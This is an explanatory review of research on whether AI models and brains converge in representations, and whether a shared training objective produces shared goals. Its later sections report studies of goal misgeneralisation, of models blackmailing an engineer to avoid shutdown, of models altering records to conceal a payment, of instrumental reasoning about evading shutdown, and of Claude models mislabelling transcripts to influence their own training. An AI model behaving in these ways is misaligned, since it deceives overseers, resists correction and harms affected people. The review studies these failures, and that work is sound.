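Bangachev and colleagues suggest that different models represent the same attributes of things but weight them differently. A beach photograph might have the attributes sand, sea and people, each represented by a direction in the model's activity. Two photographs that share many attributes will be close together in any good model, but their exact distance will depend on how much weight the model gives to sand or people, which can vary with its objective, data and architecture.

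To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to extract features from 24 models of images, text or both. The sparse features usually had more neighbours in common across models than the original activity did, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if each model's representation contains random error that shrinks with more data. The disagreement grew roughly in proportion to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency, so models would disagree about twice as much on a word four times as rare.

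These results make the explanation plausible and are the closest thing to a defence of the original hypothesis against its recent critics. Bangachev and colleagues also offer a different account of why wider models look more alike. A wider layer has more room for separate attribute directions, so the attributes interfere less with one another and the shared structure becomes clearer. This may contribute to the similarity, but it can't replace the chance effect that Gröger and colleagues found. Wide layers can still score highly after the captions are shuffled, even though shuffling removes any connection between an image's attributes and those of its paired text.

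Models trained on different objectives might also have the same neighbours but different distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised model trained with either of two contrastive losses. If one loss leads to a squared distance *D*, the other leads to 2(1 − exp(−*D*/(2*t*))), where *t* is a constant. For *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73, which changes their ratios but keeps their order. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs of learners had exactly the same order of distances among eight inputs after about 17 billion examples, but none did after 268 million.

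The theory did not hold in real networks. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 small photographs, and none of the 64 pairs passed their test for agreement, even on nearest neighbours. A single rule for stretching the distances also explained almost no more of the difference between pretrained vision and language models than simple rescaling and shifting did. Changing the objective may therefore alter more than the distances, at least in networks of this size.

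### Before and after a language model's decision

Similarity between models can also vary within a single pass. Usama and Chang divided each language model's layers at what they call the decision stage, the point where their probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.875 before this stage and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 pairs. They conclude that language models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

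These are raw scores, so the width problem applies to them. Models of this size typically have a few thousand units per layer. For random data with 3,000 units, the chance level of CKA would be 0.79 on all 800 problems and 0.94 on a group of 200. The score of 0.875 could be far above chance or not much above it, depending on the effective dimension of the activity, and only shuffling would show which. Width is less likely to explain the drop, because a language model's layers normally all have the same width and the problems were the same at both stages, but the effective dimension could still have changed between them.

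There are other reasons to doubt the size of the drop. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision stage. Some of the drop could come from differences between the models' vocabularies, since the last layers prepare a choice among tokens and different models split text into different tokens.

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. Width probably doesn't explain this difference, because five-neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and its chance level was only about 0.02. The difference was clear for science questions and common misconceptions, negligible for everyday reasoning, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA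 was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a question they can't solve, which makes their activity less distinctive. As evidence, they report that all six models they tested showed a moderate correlation between difficulty and how widely attention was spread. They explain the exception by saying that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly. That would fit the idea that constrained tasks leave fewer solutions, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

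They found that untrained models had higher CKA than trained ones, and the same holds for neighbour overlap, which was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Width can't fully explain this result either. Untrained networks might group questions by wording or length, and training might replace those groupings with ones that differ between models.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reached a different result in a smaller comparison, which tested trained and untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 on a few dozen words and phrases. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.81 for the untrained models and only 0.01 for the trained ones, but neighbour overlap rose from 0.05–0.06 before training to 0.18–0.30 afterwards. The paper attributes the low CKA to a few units with extremely large activity, which can dominate the measure.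 It covered only one pair of models, so it doesn't overturn Usama and Chang's result, but it shows that training can lower models' similarity as measured by CKA while increasing their neighbour overlap.

### One prediction objective with different inputs

Some world models are neural networks trained directly to predict how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, used such models to test whether a shared objective can make different representations converge. They kept the predictor's architecture and the training environment the same and varied the vision model that supplied its input. The vision models had learned in different ways, such as by matching images with text or reconstructing missing parts of images. Each predictor had the same task of predicting its vision model's representation of the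 next scene.

Li and colleagues measured how many neighbours each predictor shared with a reference predictor, which used a small version of DINOv2. After one round of training, the overlap was usually lower than the overlap between the vision models, so the predictors had not simply copied their inputs. The overlap then often rose over the next nine rounds, mainly for predictors whose vision models were Transformers. Those predictors did not generally become more like their own vision models during this time, which suggests they were converging on something they had learned from the prediction task.

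The predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional vision model, did not converge with the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but it was also much worse at planning. In an object-pushing task, for example, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference. Its representation could have stayed different because it had learned the task poorly. The experiment also had no group trained on another objective, and all the predictors learned from the same scenes, so the data may have caused some of the convergence.

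### Translating embeddings and transferring activity

If two models' representations have the same structure, it should be possible to translate between them. Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could translate text embeddings from one model to another without paired data, meaning that they never gave the method both models' embeddings of the same text. One constraint was *cycle consistency*, which requires an embedding to return to its original position after translation into the other model's space and back.

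The earlier example of a cat, a dog and a truck shows why this can work. Each photograph had a different pair of similarities to the other two, so someone given the three unlabeled points from each network could still match them. The task is much harder with thousands of texts and imperfect agreement, so success suggests that text-embedding models share much of their overall structure.

This is some of the best evidence for convergence, but the models all process text, often with similar architectures and overlapping training data, so it doesn't show that images and text lead to the same representation. Researchers have also matched images with text without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues point out that these results come from restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 classes of image, and do not extend to large, realistic collections.

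*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* describes a test of whether one language model can use another's internal activity. A small network was first trained on paired examples to convert activity from the middle of one model into the corresponding activity of another. In three pairs of models, the converted activity for 20 new questions was closest to the target model's own activity for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. In a fourth pair, with FLAN-T5 as the target, the match was no better than chance. FLAN-T5 was the only model tested in which each token could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

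The next step was to insert the converted activity into the target model as it responded to the prompt "Answer:". If the transfer worked, the resulting text should have been closer to the original question than to the other 19. This happened in seven of 30 trials when Qwen2's activity went into Phi-3, and in none when the inserted activity came from an unrelated question. The effect was barely statistically significant, and the trials were not fully independent because they used ten questions three times each. The text usually didn't answer the question. For instance, after receiving activity from a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

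In the other two pairs, Mistral was the target, and all 30 trials failed for each pair, although the conversion step had worked about as well as it did for Phi-3. The transfers may have failed because the activity was inserted at the wrong layer or because the experiment used a compressed version of Mistral. In these pairs, a good match between the models' activity was not enough for the transfer to work.

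## Do brains and artificial networks converge?

Artificial networks may resemble one another because engineers build and train them in similar ways. Brains grow from living cells and probably don't learn by ordinary gradient descent, so shared design is less likely to explain any resemblance between brains and networks. To look for such a resemblance, researchers record brain activity while people or animals see images or take in language, then compare it with a network's response to the same material. Human studies usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow. The signal lags behind neural activity by several seconds and averages over many neurons.

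Researchers can then compare similarity tables, as they do for two networks, or use a *fitted map*. To fit a map, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts the response at each recorded spot in the brain, then test it on new stimuli. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is the *brain score*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used fitted maps.

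A fitted map is the less strict method. Networks A and B, the two that copied their inputs, would get a perfect score despite the different angles between their hidden codes. The map also runs only from the network to the brain, so a network could score perfectly while containing much that the brain region lacks.

Other problems lower scores. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) points out that brain data are noisy and limited, and that people's brains differ in anatomy and function. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

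### What is the brain's objective?

Natural selection shaped brains for reproductive fitness, but nobody knows what objective, if any, a brain region optimises as it learns. Researchers usually assume one that suits the region, such as recognising objects for visual areas or predicting the next word for language areas. If a network trained on that objective resembles the region, they may take this as evidence for the assumption.

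*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) argues that comparing a network with the brain can fail to reveal the brain's objective, for two reasons. Different objectives can share a solution, so a match doesn't identify the brain's objective. And even a network trained on exactly the right objective might not match the brain, because one objective can have many solutions.

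Next-word prediction doesn't seem to fully explain why language models resemble brains. Merlin and Toneva, whose work López-Cardona and colleagues review, found that some resemblance remained after they controlled for prediction accuracy and information about individual words. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in prediction did not increase the match.

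### Do better models look more like brains?

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 networks with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models received the photographs, and the 36 language models received a caption for each one. The researchers used a form of CKA to compare each model with 180 brain regions, then averaged the scores of the nine regions (5%) that matched it best.

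Models that performed better tended to have higher brain-similarity scores. The correlation between performance and brain similarity was 0.89 for language models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and 0.53 for vision models. In a straight-line fit, performance accounts for about 78% of the variation in brain similarity among language models and 28% among vision models.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. One family of vision models reached about 85% of its maximum brain similarity after 20% of training. In a family of language models, brain similarity levelled off after about 10% of training, when test scores had reached only about half their maximum. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance.

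A network might learn broad categories early because they account for the largest differences in its data, so the timing doesn't show that later skills depend on them. In the middle layers of the language models, brain similarity fell somewhat after the first tenth of training, while performance kept improving.

The correlation of 0.89 should also be interpreted with caution. Some of the 36 language models are fine-tuned versions of others, so they aren't independent cases. Larger models tend to perform better and have wider layers. Width can affect CKA, and Shen and colleagues don't report shuffled scores like those Gröger and colleagues used to correct for it. They got similar rankings from measures based on nearest neighbours, though, so the trend is probably not just an effect of width. But people saw pictures while the language models read captions, so the match presumably reflects the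 content of the scenes more than how language is processed.

Even models with higher scores did not all match the brain in the same way. When Shen and colleagues grouped models by which brain regions they matched at which depth, models in the same group mostly had similar architectures.

López-Cardona and colleagues tested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis through a qualitative review of earlier studies. If models and brains both approach one representation of the world, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models trained on more kinds of input should all have representations more like the brain's. They concluded that the evidence generally supports the hypothesis, though not uniformly.

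The support is weaker in some studies with stricter controls. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Aw and colleagues found that training on many kinds of instruction improved the match by 6% on average, while Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for size. Small and colleagues found that combining kinds of input helped in language and social regions, but not in visual areas.

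The review also found that the match usually peaks in a language model's middle layers. The next-token objective acts most directly on the final layers, so the match probably reflects the meaning of the text more than the last steps of choosing a word.

### Grid cells

Navigation offers a more precise test. A *grid cell* is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex that fires whenever an animal reaches any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells in the same *module* have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. Damage to these cells impairs *path integration*, the ability to track position from one's own movements.

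In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like patterns. Banino and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that these representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Cueva and Wei also found grids, though theirs were mostly square. If a hexagonal code followed from the task itself, this would be a striking case of convergence between individual neurons and artificial units.

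Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, settings and output formats. Most learned to track position in a simulated room 2.2 metres wide to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted as a possible success if just one unit passed the threshold.

Whether grids appeared depended on the output format. No grids appeared when the networks had to report coordinates, or when they had to reproduce simulated *place cells*, which are active around particular spots, if each cell's activity was a simple bump. Grids appeared when the researchers subtracted a wider bump from each narrow one, so that activity was high at the centre and suppressed in a ring around it.

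The subtraction matters because any pattern across a room is a sum of waves of different lengths. Let *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ be the widths of the narrow and wide bumps, each with the same total activity. In an idealised large room, the strength of a wave of length *λ* in the target is

exp(−*σ*₁²*k*²/2) − exp(−*σ*₂²*k*²/2), where *k* = 2π/*λ*.

With only the narrow bump, the second term is missing and the longest waves are the strongest, so no particular spacing stands out. The subtraction cancels the longest waves and creates a peak at

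*k*² = 2 ln(*σ*₂²/*σ*₁²) / (*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²).

For target widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest wave is about 78 centimetres long, and doubling both widths doubles the wavelength. Three such waves, with directions 60 degrees apart, add up to a hexagonal lattice. The researcher's choice of target therefore favours a grid and sets its spacing. In the trained networks, the spacing increased with the width of the target.

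Even this target didn't always produce grids. Moderate changes in width could remove them, and so could giving the simulated place cells varied sizes and several active spots each, as real place cells have. The networks tracked position just as well without grids. When grids did form, they formed only one module, while real animals have several.

### The reply and the present dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link between grid cells and path integration. In three architectures, they found that broad place cells led to square grids. Adding a suppressed ring around each place field led to irregular patterns, and also preventing negative activity or connections led to hexagons. They treat these conditions as simple, biologically plausible constraints. They also found that the hexagonal patterns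 reported by Banino and colleagues were no more regular than smoothed noise.

One of the three architectures doesn't track movement at all, so path integration can't be necessary for hexagons to appear. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) emphasize this point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They also respond to a separate reply from Sorscher's group, which had argued that the result was robust to the width of the targets. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, that reply tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while they tested 8 to 20. They repeated the wider test with networks as large as those in the reply, and the grids were still sensitive to width.

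Both sides agree that the form of the target matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether the target is a reasonable model of the brain and whether path integration explains the grid cells. The critics have the better case on the first question, because Dorrell and Whittington (2026) report in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that nobody has observed place cells with the suppressed ring the target requires. Dorrell and Whittington are less troubled by the sensitivity to settings, since the brain could use the settings that work.

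Dorrell and Whittington still conclude that path integration is part of the explanation. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal grids, but the grids fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart, which experiments have not found in animals. Adding path integration aligns the two orientations. To get several modules, a model also needs an encoding objective that stops rewarding it for further separating positions it already distinguishes well. Its activity has to be limited and never negative, and it must have few neurons. With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are the best code whether or not the model performs path integration.

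Dorrell and Whittington are not neutral reviewers, since they developed one of the two models they credit with deriving several modules. But the other model comes from Schaeffer's group, and the 2022 critique proposed a similar list of conditions. Both camps now seem to accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce the grid. The grid is a solution to a richer objective, which researchers put together already knowing what the grid looked like.

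Networks with grid units also seem to track position differently from brains. In the leading account of the brain, some grid cells fire only when the animal moves in a particular direction, and they shift activity to the cells for the next position. Measured connections between neurons fit this account. In standard recurrent networks, units that are active in parallel stripes across the environment seem to do the tracking, and the networks can track position without their grid units. Dorrell and Whittington call this difference an open puzzle.

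### How unlike systems can score well

In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues used fitted maps to predict activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice. Networks trained on path integration predicted this activity almost as well as recordings from other mice did. But Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that such networks had few grid cells and only one grid spacing.

They suggest that some networks score well because their activity varies in many independent directions, which gives the fitted map more material to combine. They measured this with the *participation ratio*,

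(Σ *λ*ᵢ)² / Σ *λ*ᵢ²,

where *λ*ᵢ is the variance along direction *i*. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. Networks with higher ratios had higher scores for mice, and other groups found the same relation for monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete caution that this correlation is not yet strong evidence.

A high participation ratio might also be a real similarity between networks and brains. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people's visual areas spread information over a very large number of dimensions, many of which different people share. A network with few dimensions could not match that. To separate the two explanations, researchers can compare trained networks with untrained ones that have equally varied activity, much as Lin and colleagues tried to do for language.

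### The same images and human text

Most of the stimuli in these studies are ordinary photographs or human language, the kinds of material that brains have adapted to and networks have trained on. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, acknowledge that shared image statistics, similar tasks and suitable architectures could explain why networks resemble visual areas of the brain, but argue that brains and networks learn so differently that a deeper constraint must be at work. They propose that this constraint is efficient prediction under changing conditions, which favours features that stay reliable from one setting to another.

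Brains and artificial networks learn by different methods, so their similarities are less likely to be an accident of one method. The data could still be the cause, because two different methods could both pick up the same regularities in photographs. Dittrich and Kinne propose a better test that keeps the data and architecture fixed and varies the range of changing conditions a network experiences. If they are right, networks trained under conditions more like an animal's should match its brain better, even when they are no more accurate.

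Language models raise a further problem because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that predicts human writing well will pick up distinctions that human brains make, so the resulting similarity is closer to shared ancestry than to independent convergence. Vision models trained on human labels or captions have some of the same problem. Bird and mammal brains, by contrast, did not learn from each other's output, although both inherited a pallium from a common ancestor.

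### Shared and idiosyncratic dimensions

A single similarity score doesn't show what two systems have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, addressed this by comparing 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke each model's similarity table into 50 dimensions, each a list of weights, one per photograph. A dimension's weights might be high for animals and near zero for everything else.

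They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models one to one and measured agreement by the squared cosine. If a dimension's weights for a cat, a dog and a truck are (2, 1, 0) and those of its match in another model are (1, 2, 0), the agreement is 4²/(5 × 5), or 0.64. A dimension's *universality* is its average agreement with its matches in the other models, corrected for chance.

The dimensions' universality ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54, compared with a typical ceiling of 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model. People looked at the highest-weighted photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. In 80% of the high-universality dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or concept, and sometimes a similar appearance. Only 4% of these dimensions had no clear pattern, compared with 78% of the low-universality dimensions.

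Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area (a correlation of 0.74). In another test, people had chosen the odd one out of three pictures. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choices slightly better than the other half (42% against 37%, with guessing at 33%). But the idiosyncratic dimensions contributed about as much as the universal ones to each model's own similarity table, so much of what a network represents is peculiar to it.

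Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither architecture nor objective nor training data alone accounts for universality. This may understate the role of the objective. In one of their comparisons, 23 networks had the same architecture and training images and differed only in their task. Task type explained about 60% of the variation in universality, and the networks that classified objects or scenes scored highest. However, all 23 scored well below the typical model, so the comparison may be weak evidence about models with broader training. The photographs also came from a collection organised by human object categories, which makes shared categories easier to find, although the relation to brains persisted after the researchers controlled for category structure.

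For vision, this is good evidence that brains and networks converge in some of the information they hold, particularly about the kind of object in view. The evidence that they behave alike is weaker, and neither kind of evidence shows that they use the same mechanisms. Researchers know enough about grid cells in the brain to compare mechanisms there, and the usual trained networks appear to work differently.

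Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete give a reason to expect this pattern. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs must somehow represent round red objects, but it could spread that information across neurons in many ways. Which one a brain uses may depend on energy costs, the number of neurons available and what other regions do with the signal, none of which the task specifies.

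## Does a shared objective produce shared goals?

Systems that do equally well on one objective can still have different goals. A trained system's *goal* here means whatever outcome its behaviour reliably leads to across different conditions. It needn't match the objective, and the system needn't be aware of it. Several goals can earn the same reward in training, so the difference may not show until conditions change and those goals lead to different actions.

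### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this version, rewarding them only for getting the coin, and then tested them with the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. They had learned to go right, which during training earned the same reward as going for the coin.

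*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that falls into lava has a different problem, a loss of skill. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes. If the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*, the probability of the path is

*p*(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*),

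where *η*(*R*) is how plausible each reward function was beforehand. A similar sum covers fixed rules of behaviour that have no goal. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from what the agents did.

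Counting coins alone can be misleading, because an agent heading for the end of a level will often come across the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels where it was placed at random. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the difference.

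Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that always ran right and hit the coin by accident in half of those levels would lose only 1% of the available reward, yet a penalty of roughly that size was enough to change what most agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level also led an agent to find coins anywhere.

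Agents needed more variety in other games. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Which wrong goal an agent learns

When two goals earn the same reward, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. In another version of the maze, researchers trained agents to reach a yellow line. When the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Pursuing either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and how it learned.

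A system can also learn the wrong goal because that goal gives more frequent feedback. In one game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When researchers put them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained from different random starts, so the agents converged on a goal, although it wasn't the one they were rewarded for. The agents also shared a design, a learning algorithm and a set of levels, any of which could have favoured that goal.

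Parts of a single agent can also diverge. These agents used an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which the critic estimates future reward and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned from the same reward in the same levels but responded to different features. They had different jobs, so this result is only suggestive of what two complete agents would do.

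### Equal scores on the test, different behaviour elsewhere

An older experiment on language found large differences between almost identical systems. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

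All the versions began from the same pretrained weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the random weights of the final classifier and in how training grouped the examples. The more successful versions used sentence structure, while the others mostly checked which words appeared. Later work found that the two groups lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape. The versions differed in strategy more than in goals, but they show that models with matching scores on one set of questions can perform differently on another.

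Safety training provides a more recent example. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe attempts by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to stop them from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers tried several kinds of training data:

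| Training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the assistant declining to misbehave | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the assistant also explaining its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the previous data | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet 3 million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas. It also reduced misbehaviour in a broader audit of situations outside the tests, whereas training on the imitation dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only on the tests. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%,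 although this material didn't resemble the blackmail test.

Two released models repeat the pattern of the BERT experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation dilemmas, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 both had blackmail rates at or near zero, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training. This comparison is less controlled than McCoy's because the models differ in much more than that dataset. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully know why some data carries over better. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

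### Instrumental reasoning during training

Training can also change behaviour that the objective doesn't directly reward. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model learned first to imitate example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

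The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios, designed to elicit instrumental reasoning such as evading shutdown or deceiving people to complete a task. They used another language model to judge the responses. The share judged to show such reasoning was 25.0% after the imitation stage, 38.2% after the training on pairs, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end.

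The early rise is less certain than the later fall. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the copies tested on either side of step 200 scored only 34.2% and 38.2%. A second judge agreed with the first on just 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The fall from the first stage to the last is better supported, because 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental reasoning and only three started. A larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut off some of the model's reasoning, especially if it reasoned longer after more training.

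A reward for correct mathematics gives a model little direct reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Two copies trained on the same reward but stopped at different points could respond very differently to scenarios involving shutdown. That would be weaker evidence against convergence than a difference between equally successful systems, since the later copy would presumably also be better at mathematics.

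### One scenario, six developers

Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers on tests, but their misconduct varies much more. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models 20 times each through a fictional scenario in which the founder of a failed startup asks an AI agent for help that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The table shows how many times each model altered company records in a way that could conceal the evidence.

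| Developer | Runs with altered records, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4: 20 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 19 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6: 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 17; GPT-5.5: 13 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash: 13; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 0 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 8; Opus 4.7: 3; Opus 4.5: 2; Opus 4.8: 1; Sonnet 4.6: 0 |

With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0% to 16% for a model that never altered the records and 84% to 100% for one that always did, so chance can't explain the gap between these extremes. The choice of scenario might explain it, because the researchers searched for situations that produced failures and refined this one mainly on two models. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking. The models' objectives also differed because each company has its own safety training. The range of results therefore doesn't show that one objective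 produced many goals.

In another test, models from one company had similar preferences. The models read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and labelled whether it had complied. They were told that the correct label, "non-compliant", would help train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. When the stated consequence was reversed, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, which suggests that it was trying to influence the training.

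The Claude models probably agree because one company trained them all with similar methods. The test was also more likely to detect agreement among them than among rival models, since the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend.

### The argument from human evolution

For billions of years, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. Yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. People want things such as food, sex and friendship, which usually led to descendants in the conditions where humans evolved. If a long process with a simple objective didn't produce creatures that want that objective, training an AI on a reward may not make it want what the reward is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Langosco and colleagues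 draw the same comparison, noting that eating rich food is a simpler aim than maximising fitness and gives more frequent feedback.

Some critics reply that evolution succeeded. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence greatly increased human fitness. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* objects that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Both points are about performance, and the CoinRun agents also performed well as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

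*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues instead that fitness is the wrong thing to compare with people's goals, because it measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and selection produces the traits themselves. On this view, AIs should mostly do the things that training selected for. This is a useful correction, but the problem remains, because training in CoinRun also selected for running right, and the agents kept doing it.

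### Genomes and networks

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a more fundamental objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He points out that human evolution worked on two levels. Selection changed genes, and genes set up a brain that then learned for itself. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one small change to the population's genes. Selection couldn't correct anything a particular brain learned, and most of that learning disappeared when its owner died. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour. Pope concludes that the gap between what humans want and what increases their fitness came from this two-level arrangement, and that AI developers have no reason to copy it.

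Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system meeting new conditions. The CoinRun agents had the same weights before and after the coin moved, but the brain of each person alive today learned in modern conditions from the start. An ancient and a modern human are therefore more like two agents trained on different levels.

That is right about brains but less convincing about genomes. Selection shaped how people learn, including what they find rewarding, under ancestral conditions, and people now live in a very different world with much the same inheritance. At the level of the genome, evolution did produce something that was later exposed to new conditions. The comparison with a network whose weights are fixed after training is still imperfect.

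*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* gives two other answers. The first is that if every person is a new training run, then goals depend heavily on the details of each run's data and conditions, which is hardly reassuring when developers keep changing both. The second is that evidence has to count in both directions. If people had turned out to care mostly about genetic fitness, everyone would have taken it as a sign that training instils its objective, so the opposite result must be some evidence that it doesn't. This defeats the claim that evolution provides no evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence strong. The more evolution and AI training differ, the less we can infer about one from the other.

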